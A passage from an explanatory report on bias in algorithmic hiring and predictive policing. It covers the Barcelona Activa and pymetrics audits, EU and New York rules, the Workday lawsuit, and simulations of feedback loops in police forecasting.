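Analysts pick the shortlist, but the platform may also contribute to the fall in women's share between the matched candidates and the shortlist, because it helps determine the order in which analysts see the profiles. Suppose a search returns 50 men and 50 women, and the analyst reads the first 40 profiles and shortlists one in five of each sex. If the platform has put 25 men and 15 women in the first 40, the shortlist will contain 5 men and 3 women. An analyst who read all 100 profiles and preferred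 men could produce the same shortlist. A log of the order of the results and the profiles opened would help distinguish these two explanations, but the agency doesn't have one.

The candidates may also have differed in skills, work experience or whether they met the job's requirements, none of which the dataset records. It does include education, which complicates the comparison between women and men. Analysts shortlisted people in most of the higher education categories at rates 40 to 42% below those of high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women were 58 to 62% of several of the higher categories and 37% of people with a secondary certificate.

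A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Of 1,000 graduates, 600 are women, and of 1,000 school leavers, 370 are women. An analyst who ignores sex shortlists 6% of the graduates and 10% of the school leavers. The shortlist then includes 73 of the 970 women and 87 of the 1,030 men, an impact ratio of 0.89. Education could therefore explain part of the gap, but in this example it doesn't lower the ratio as far as 0.76 or 0.79. Nor would it necessarily justify the gap, since an employer may have no good reason to reject people for being overqualified.

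Missing data also make the ratios uncertain. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24.0% of records lack gender and 14.5% lack country of origin. If women who left the gender question blank fared differently from those who answered it, the true ratios could be higher or lower. The 24% is hard to reconcile with the group sizes. Removing that share from 497,000 records leaves about 378,000, but the women and men together account for more than 480,000. Perhaps the 24% refers to people, while the group sizes count pairings of people with vacancies.

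The most dramatic finding may be an error in the data. The dataset contains nobody aged 55 or over, though that group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force. Galdón-Clavell calls this structural exclusion, but acknowledges that someone may have applied an age cutoff or removed records while preparing the data. That seems the most likely explanation, because age filters and reluctant employers could make older candidates rare but could hardly reduce them to zero in half a million records over five years. Barcelona Activa could check by counting the people aged 55 or over in its own registration files.

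### Continuous monitoring

An auditor would have found a large gender gap in 2017 but a small one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends that, alongside independent audits, organisations continuously calculate fairness measures for each group and stage, and set thresholds that trigger a review. The agency would first have to start recording search terms and analysts' decisions, and require documentation and test results from vendors before buying their software.

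An agency that makes 20 comparisons a month at the 5% significance level will average one false alarm a month even if it treats everyone fairly. It needs a stricter threshold, as in the MTikGuard audit, and for small groups it may need to combine several months of data. Galdón-Clavell also suggests that independent evaluation providers could support the monitoring, a service that firms like Eticas could sell.

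Barcelona's service has changed since the audit period. In April 2025 the city council launched a new employment website with an AI assistant that suggests jobs based on users' skills and interests (Barcelona City Council, 2025). The older figures can't show whether the assistant's suggestions treat women and men alike.

### The EU's rules for hiring systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the law, lists CV-sorting software as an example. The system's developer, called the provider, must manage its risks, examine the data for bias and ensure that the software keeps logs. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and give customers the information they need to interpret the results. Organisations that use the system, called deployers, must tell people when it helps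 to make decisions about them. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

Several of these duties address gaps in the Barcelona stage map. Logs could show which filters an analyst used, and the vendor would have to explain more about its ranking. The Act would do less about an employer's unreasonable requirements or an analyst's unwritten criteria. It might not cover TalentClue, because a simple keyword search may not count as AI, and the vendor hasn't disclosed how its search works.

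Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems' performance after release. In hiring, however, the deployer holds much of the necessary data. TalentClue's developer can't tell whether women reach fewer shortlists unless its customers share their records, and the customers can't explain a gap without knowing how the platform ranks people. Galdón-Clavell recommends closer coordination between providers and deployers.

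None of these duties apply to hiring systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help organisations whose records, like Barcelona Activa's, lack information about the groups they need to compare.

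### The draft standard on bias testing

The Act states what providers must achieve and leaves much of the method to technical standards. Providers who follow a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU cited the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It opened for public comment that same month, and the German standards body DIN lists a November edition in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

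If national standards bodies approve the draft after the comment period, it may not need a second, formal vote. The European standards organisations adopted this shortcut in 2025 to speed up their work, according to a trade union publication, the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process.

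The draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, choose a fairness measure for each risk and justify it, and set the acceptable margin of error before testing. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, welcomes the draft's acknowledgement that no system can optimise every measure at once. Setting margins in advance is also useful because it stops a provider from choosing them to fit its test results.

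The draft would require providers to test the data and the system's output, but it only recommends that they test real-world outcomes. A vendor could therefore comply by showing that its search results were balanced, without anyone checking who reached the shortlists. As Napolitano points out, most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance. They will record their choices in a "bias profile" for the authorities, and rejected candidates will have no right to see it.

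## One vendor's hiring models across 156 employers

The Barcelona audit had five years of one agency's records but nothing from the company that supplied the agency's search software. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) instead obtained data from a vendor, pymetrics, whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the contract, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not stop them from publishing.

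The system in this study is a labour market. Job seekers usually apply to several employers, and one rejection does less harm if the next employer assesses them independently. When many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, they may all reject the same people. The vendor's records can reveal this because each applicant keeps the same ID across employers, whereas a single employer doesn't know how its applicants fared elsewhere.

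### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that are meant to measure traits such as planning ability, trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. The software turns their play into a list of numbers. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses the results if the person applies for another job within 330 days.

For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the vendor's database. The client therefore influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples. If those employees come mostly from one racial group, and groups differ in how they play the games, the model can favour that group without any information about race. pymetrics says it adjusts each model to prevent this.

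The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. Based on the same games, someone might score 0.62 for an analyst job at a bank and 0.44 for a sales job at a retailer, and get a recommendation only for the bank job. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, and the models recommended 58.2% of applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues count everyone else as rejected because employers are unlikely to read thousands of applications by hand, but they don't know what the employers actually did. Some employers saw three colour bands or five tiers instead of a yes or no. In earlier research on smaller applicant pools, recruiters still shortlisted 18 to 31% of the people an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

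### One average and hundreds of positions

The researchers calculated selection rates for all positions together, then tested each position separately if at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the White rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
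| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

Overall, the vendor easily passes the four-fifths rule. According to Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, the vendor's researchers had earlier reported a similar Black–White ratio of 0.93 for about 400,000 candidates. But more than a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that fail the rule.

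Bommasani and colleagues argue that adverse impact should be measured for each position, because the American guidelines are about whether an employer's selection for a particular job is fair. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal. Grouping positions by occupation is nearly as misleading as pooling them all. Black applicants for computing and mathematical jobs had a passing ratio of 0.81 overall, but 8 of the 48 positions in that group had adverse impact on them.

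The gaps in the failing positions were large. If the models had recommended Black applicants in those positions at the rate of the most selected group, they would have made 11,513 more recommendations on 39,986 applications, or 29 more for every 100. That alone would have raised the overall Black selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the White rate. Black applicants must therefore have done comparatively well in the remaining positions, or applied more often to positions where the models recommended most people. Either would help bring the average back above the threshold.

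The researchers also give an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, which seems to be an average of the ratios for individual positions, each measured against the group that did best in that position. This figure passes too, so averaging more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

### Testing hundreds of positions at once

To count as adverse impact, a disparity had to be statistically significant as well as give a ratio below 0.8. Suppose a model recommends a share s₁ of the n₁ applicants in the most selected group and a share s₂ of the n₂ applicants in another, and p is the share it recommends in the two groups together. The test statistic is:

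z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

A z value of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If a model recommends 240 of 400 White applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and z is 3.5, so the position fails. If it recommends 48 of 80 White applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants, the ratio is the same but z is only 1.6, so the position passes because chance could easily produce such a gap.

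In 772 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 39 significant differences, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/772, the second with 0.05 × 2/772, and so on. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be flukes. The Holm correction in the MTikGuard audit is stricter because it limits the chance of even one fluke.

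The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The higher figure may still matter, since a regulator can investigate one employer without testing 771 other positions.

Neither figure is adjusted for how the comparison group is chosen. The group with the highest selection rate in a position is partly there by luck, especially if it is small, so comparing everyone else with it exaggerates the gaps somewhat. The problem grows when the analysis divides people more finely, because the comparison group is then the one with the highest selection rate among more and smaller groups. This affects the finding that Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, a much higher share than for Black applicants as a whole.

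### Rejected everywhere

The second question in the study concerns individuals of any race. Systemic rejection means that a person fails at every position they apply to. Some people will have this bad luck even if employers decide independently, so the researchers needed a baseline. If an applicant tries k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance that independent decisions would reject them everywhere is:

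(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × ... × (1 − sₖ)

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, which reject 50%, 40% and 30% of them. If the employers decided independently, all three would reject 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of the applicants, or 60 people. If they ranked the applicants in the same order, all three would reject the 300 people whom the most lenient employer rejected. If the records show that all three rejected 120 people, their rejections overlap more than chance would predict, though far from completely.

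In the pymetrics data, 10% of the people who applied to four positions were rejected by all of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline uses the selection rates of the positions each person applied to, and the observed rate was above it for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people, and 84% of applicants applied just once.

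Some of the overlap was automatic because employers shared 42 of the models. A person rejected by a shared model at one company will get the same score at any other company that uses it. But few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so most of the overlap must come from different models that scored the same people similarly.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and two co-authors, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the independent baseline predicted systemic rejection well. For example, it predicted that 6.4% of applicants with ten applications would hear from nobody, and the actual figure was 3.2% (4 out of 124). Across all application counts, chance could explain the differences (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess in their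 own data may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing to isolate the effect of race, sex and age. Real applicants differ in experience and ability, so employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates even if they shared no software. An experiment that removes most of those differences can't show how often real people are rejected by every employer they apply to when employers decide separately.

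### How many applications would be enough

People might also fail everywhere because they apply for the wrong jobs. To check this, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through models for jobs they had never applied for, which was possible because a model always gives the same score for the same game results. The results covered 939 people and 495 models, and every person would have got at least 52 recommendations.

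People don't apply for 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they pooled the models that person had faced with every model that shared an applicant with one of those, then drew models at random from the pool. This increased the average number of models available to a person from 1.23 to 145. The share of people who failed everywhere fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, whereas it would have taken only 10 if the decisions had been independent.

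The average understates the difficulty for people with low scores. If only 52 of the 495 models would recommend someone, there is about a 6% chance that none of 25 models drawn at random would. And a recommendation only gets the application to a human recruiter.

### Other reasons for the overlap

People who keep getting rejected also keep applying, which could raise the observed rate of systemic rejection even if every decision were independent. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a first job and 400 are rejected. Half of the 600 who are accepted stop looking, and everyone else applies again. The second employer independently rejects 40% as well, so 160 people are rejected twice. That is 16% of the original applicants but 23% of the 700 who applied twice. The simulation avoids this problem because it assigns applications at random, and it still shows more overlap than the baseline. The effect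 may therefore explain part of the 4% but cannot explain the difference between 10 and 25.

Applicants' ability could explain more of the systemic rejection, since accurate models will agree in rejecting someone who is poorly suited to most jobs in their field. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted job performance, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about systemic rejection. The limitation matters less for adverse impact, because American law can require an employer to justify a disparity before anyone has established how able the rejected applicants were.

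The models may also agree for reasons unrelated to ability. They all rely on the same games, so if a person plays badly because of a headache, that result may count in their applications to other employers for almost a year. They probably also share some training data, because the negative examples for every client come from the same database. An experimenter could estimate the effect of reusing game results by letting people play again before each application and checking whether the models agree less.

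*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm has to exclude anyone. In the market it considers, firms take turns to hire the highest-ranked candidate still available. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the second may hire someone the first passed over. This argument is hard to apply to pymetrics, where a score of 0.44 stays below the cut-off however many better candidates have found work. It would apply better if employers lowered the cut-off when they ran short of candidates.

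### New York's bias audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023 under Local Law 144. Employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and they have published a summary. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes what the auditors calculate. If the software selects people, they report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. If it scores people, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. That share may be a poor measure of who gets an interview when an employer interviews only the top tenth.

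The law sets no minimum ratio. Under city guidance, employers don't have to act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, though a newer state rule on disparate impact makes ignoring them riskier.

Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and employers. A pooled audit of pymetrics could have reported a ratio of 0.90 without showing any of the 82 failing positions. An employer can also publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found matching figures in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted for tools from the vendor HireVue, and concluded that the figures probably came from the same analyses.

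Few employers have published audit reports. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, identified 13 separate reports. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, but these covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, which often includes automated screening. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the law applies only where the software plays a predominant role in the decision, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Employers judge for themselves whether their software plays such a role, and Wright and colleagues call the resulting absence of reports "null compliance".

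Wright and colleagues found that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below that threshold. Both can be true because the reports in the first review contained about 30 ratios each, so a report could include a low ratio even if most of its ratios were above 0.8. None of the low ratios in the second review came from comparing the sexes alone. Some audits are hard to take seriously, including one whose auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.

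In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these missing answers could change the published ratios. Suppose a tool selects 52 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and another 150 applicants have not stated their race. If all 150 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 52 out of 250, or 21%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 202 out of 250, or 81%. With these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing answers had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

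The pymetrics data have the same weakness, since about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that complete data would reveal more adverse impact, because more positions would have enough applicants to test. That seems right for the number of affected positions and applications, but the ratios could move in either direction, as in Barcelona.

Enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, has been weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law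 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation still treated the comptroller's findings as the key development under the law.

### The Workday lawsuit

An American court is considering whether a vendor can be liable for the effects of its software across many employers. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had blocked him from more than 100 jobs, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. The court has accepted that Workday could plausibly count as the employers' agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done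 so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each employer configures the tools and makes its own decisions, so a court would have to examine the claims job by job. Bommasani and colleagues exposed disparities by examining individual jobs, but in this case that approach helps Workday, because separate claims are much harder to bring. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

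## Predictive policing and feedback loops

pymetrics trained its models on people whom employers had already hired, so the models' own recommendations would take years to affect the training data much. In policing, the same thing can happen overnight. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime is most likely, and police departments send patrols there. Whatever the officers find goes into the records for the next forecast.

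### From a record to a patrol and back

The loop starts with a police department's records of when and where crimes happened. Software uses them to forecast crime in each small area, and officers patrol the areas with the highest forecasts. While there, they notice some offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded, such as drug possession. These discovered crimes enter the records and raise the area's next forecast. Reported crimes, which victims and witnesses tell the police about, depend much less on where officers patrol.

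Most of the research concerns PredPol, a commercial product whose developers adapted a model of earthquakes and aftershocks. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, explains that it divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and calculates an expected crime rate λ for each box at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-term rate and tᵢ is the time of each past crime. Each crime raises the rate by θω at first, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω, adding θ expected crimes in total. With illustrative values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a crime today adds 0.02 expected crimes per day at first and about half that a week later. The formula treats every record alike, whether it came from a victim's call or a passing patrol.

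### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police department's drug crime records for every day of 2011. To estimate where people actually used drugs, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents who match the city's demographics.

Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in areas outside them, but the survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

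That disparity came entirely from the old police records, because patrols had no effect on the data in this run. Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the extra crimes in later forecasts. The algorithm's forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already targeted.

PredPol's defenders object that the simulation used the wrong data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) note in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that the company says it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. The Markup (2021) adds that the study did not examine predictions the company had delivered to police. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates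 of drug use, because patrols that find extra crime would distort even a representative set of records. That is correct, but the 20% figure was an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero for burglaries, which officers seldom discover by driving past.

### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to prove why such a loop can run away. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of them, with a different colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. In the basic version, nobody else reports crimes, and the officer finds crime at the area's true rate.

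Suppose the two areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball for each. The table shows one possible sequence, leaving out days when the officer finds nothing.

| Crime found in | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| A | 5 | 2 | 71% |
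| A | 6 | 2 | 75% |

Area A now gets three-quarters of the patrols because of early luck. The records seem to justify this, since they contain three times as many crimes for A as for the other area. At the start, A's long-run share of patrols was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there was a 50% chance that one of the areas would end up with more than three-quarters.

In general, the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. Longer starting records therefore make the outcome less random, but they also preserve any imbalance they contain, and the officer never learns that the areas are the same.

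If the crime rates differ at all, the officer eventually patrols only the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where a fair division would send 52% of patrols to the area with the higher rate. The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes, and with rates so close it would take extremely long. If the urn started with 50 balls for each area, the area with the higher rate would typically need about 100,000 recorded crimes before it received even two-thirds of the patrols.

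Larger differences speed up the process, and so does discarding old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days with the Oakland drug-use estimates, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. When they paired the two areas with the most recorded crime, the top area ended up with all the patrols, although it should have received 56.7% of them.

### Correcting the records

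Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of discovered crimes, and discarding more of them where patrols are more frequent. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, and finds a crime on half of the days in each. The records then show 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. If the department keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, an average of 4.5 remain from each, which correctly indicates equal crime. In the urn model, the officer does this by drawing a second ball after finding a crime and adding a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. A department could also keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

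This correction needs no change to the forecasting software because it only filters the input data. When the researchers simulated a year of PredPol forecasts 300 times, the forecasts from unfiltered data fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct division of patrols, while those from filtered data fluctuated around it.

The filter assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If they searched people more aggressively in A and found a crime there every day, the filtered records would show 9 crimes in A and 4.5 in B. The department would conclude that A had twice as much crime.

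Reports from the public weaken the loop because they come from both areas, wherever the officer is. The table shows the share of patrols that Oakland's highest-crime area would get when paired with each of two other areas. The figures in the third row come from applying Ensign and colleagues' formula to the Oakland rates.

| Records used | Paired with the second-highest area | Paired with a randomly chosen area |
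|---|---|---|
| Correct share, in proportion to crime | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported crimes, weighted equally | 60% | 66% |
| Either kind of data, with the correction | About 57% | About 61% |

The loop persists in the third row because discovered crimes still come mostly from the area with more patrols, so that area's crime is counted twice. The remaining error is small, and if the two areas had equal crime, accurate reports would eventually return the patrols to an even split. These results depend on residents reporting crimes at the true rate in both areas. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and accept that the correction may fail without it.

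### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues examined what happens when that assumption is false. They used a 2014 survey that asked roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of residents who had been victims in the previous six months ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

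In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime and 13% of those victims reported it, so about 2.3% of residents appear in police records as victims. In Kennedy the figures were 13% and 28%, which gives 3.6%. Kennedy therefore looks about one and a half times as dangerous as Usaquén in police records, although Kennedy's residents were less likely to be victims.

The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and victimisation rate, then removed the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol on the rest and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, each one kilometre square. Patrols did not affect the data, so there was no feedback loop.

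A model trained on all the crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The one trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén 20% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126%. On average, a place in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors came from the data, not PredPol's formula.

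An obvious fix is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong places. In Usaquén, where 13% of crimes are reported, a square with ten crimes has a 25% chance of having no reports, and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives zero. Police departments would need a reporting rate for every square, which would mean surveying hundreds of tiny areas.

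The direction of the error in other cities is hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where the victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial combinations. Neighbourhoods that report little may get too few patrols, which is a different harm from the one in Oakland. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for areas whose crime records don't fit their other characteristics, but warns that such a mismatch doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

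### The Baltimore simulation

Critics of predictive policing rarely compare it with the method it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, in which analysts map past crimes and send officers where those crimes cluster. It imitated the analysts with kernel density estimation (KDE), which turns each past crime into a smooth hill on a map and adds the hills together. Short-term KDE used one month of records, which is closest to normal practice, and long-term KDE used at least a year, like PredPol.

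The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019 and used Baltimore's real crime records. Its eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the type of data (discovered crimes alone or discovered and reported crimes together). The researchers ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

Each day, the method being tested assigned officers to neighbourhoods using the records so far. If a neighbourhood had k officers, they discovered each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 50% for one officer, 75% for two and 97% for five. In the settings with reports, every crime also had a 40% chance of being reported, an average based on national reporting rates and Baltimore's mix of crimes. The discovered and reported crimes were then added to the records for the next day.

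One officer could not plausibly discover half the crimes in a neighbourhood. Akpinar and colleagues mention a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests. Arrests are not the same as discoveries, but the contrast suggests that the simulated records depend on patrols much more than real ones do, which would make the simulated feedback loop too strong.

### Racial gaps and neighbourhood gaps

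Semsar and colleagues classified each neighbourhood by its largest racial group and left out the three where that group was neither Black nor White. They measured fairness in two ways. The racial gap is the difference between the average share of officers in Black neighbourhoods and in White ones. Neighbourhood inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same number of officers and close to 1 if a single neighbourhood has them all. They also calculated both measures for the police-to-crime ratio, which is a neighbourhood's share of officers divided by its share of crime.

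The two kinds of measure can give different results. If there are two Black and two White neighbourhoods, and one of each has 20 officers while the others have none, the racial gap is zero but the Gini coefficient is 0.5.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police share in five of the eight settings. It also had the highest accuracy, meaning the share of all crimes that officers discovered, in seven. The table shows these counts and the number of settings in which each method became less fair over time.

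| Measure | PredPol was fairest | PredPol got worse | Short-term KDE got worse | Long-term KDE got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in police share | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Neighbourhood inequality (same counts for both versions) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest in most settings, both for neighbourhood inequality and for the racial gap in the police-to-crime ratio, so its advantage might disappear over a longer period. The racial gap in police share, however, grew fastest under short-term KDE in five settings. PredPol had already lost its lead in accuracy by the last day, when long-term KDE was the most accurate method in six settings.

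Coming first in five out of eight settings is also weak evidence of a smaller racial gap. If three equally good methods were compared in eight independent settings, a given method would come first in at least five about 9% of the time. These settings were not independent, since they used the same city and year.

The researchers found that methods which spread officers more evenly among neighbourhoods also tended to be more accurate. This follows partly from the detection formula, under which two officers in one neighbourhood discover 75% of its crimes and none next door, while one officer in each discovers 50% in both. The researchers found no relationship between the racial gap and accuracy.

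### Which neighbourhoods got too many officers

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of crime. When the methods used only aggravated assaults, nine of the ten neighbourhoods most often over-policed were Black, and the other was Downtown. When PredPol used all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods most often over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton, though the Black neighbourhood of Sandtown-Winchester was still on the list.

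Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations, so a shift of officers towards White neighbourhoods narrowed the racial gap at first. If Black neighbourhoods start with 55% of the officers and lose one percentage point a month, the gap shrinks for five months and then grows in the opposite direction. Semsar and colleagues found that whenever a racial gap narrowed, the method had been moving officers away from the group that started with more of them. They suspect that some of these gaps would have widened again if the simulation had run longer.

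The result for White neighbourhoods may also depend on the fixed 40% reporting rate. If reporting rates in Baltimore vary by neighbourhood, as they do in Bogotá, the direction of that result could be wrong. Semsar and colleagues also treat the city's database as a complete list of crimes, although earlier policing partly determined what it contains.

### The Los Angeles field trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a field experiment with the algorithm behind PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day, either the algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from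 cars.

The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). The number of arrests inside the boxes did differ.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in the algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
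| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

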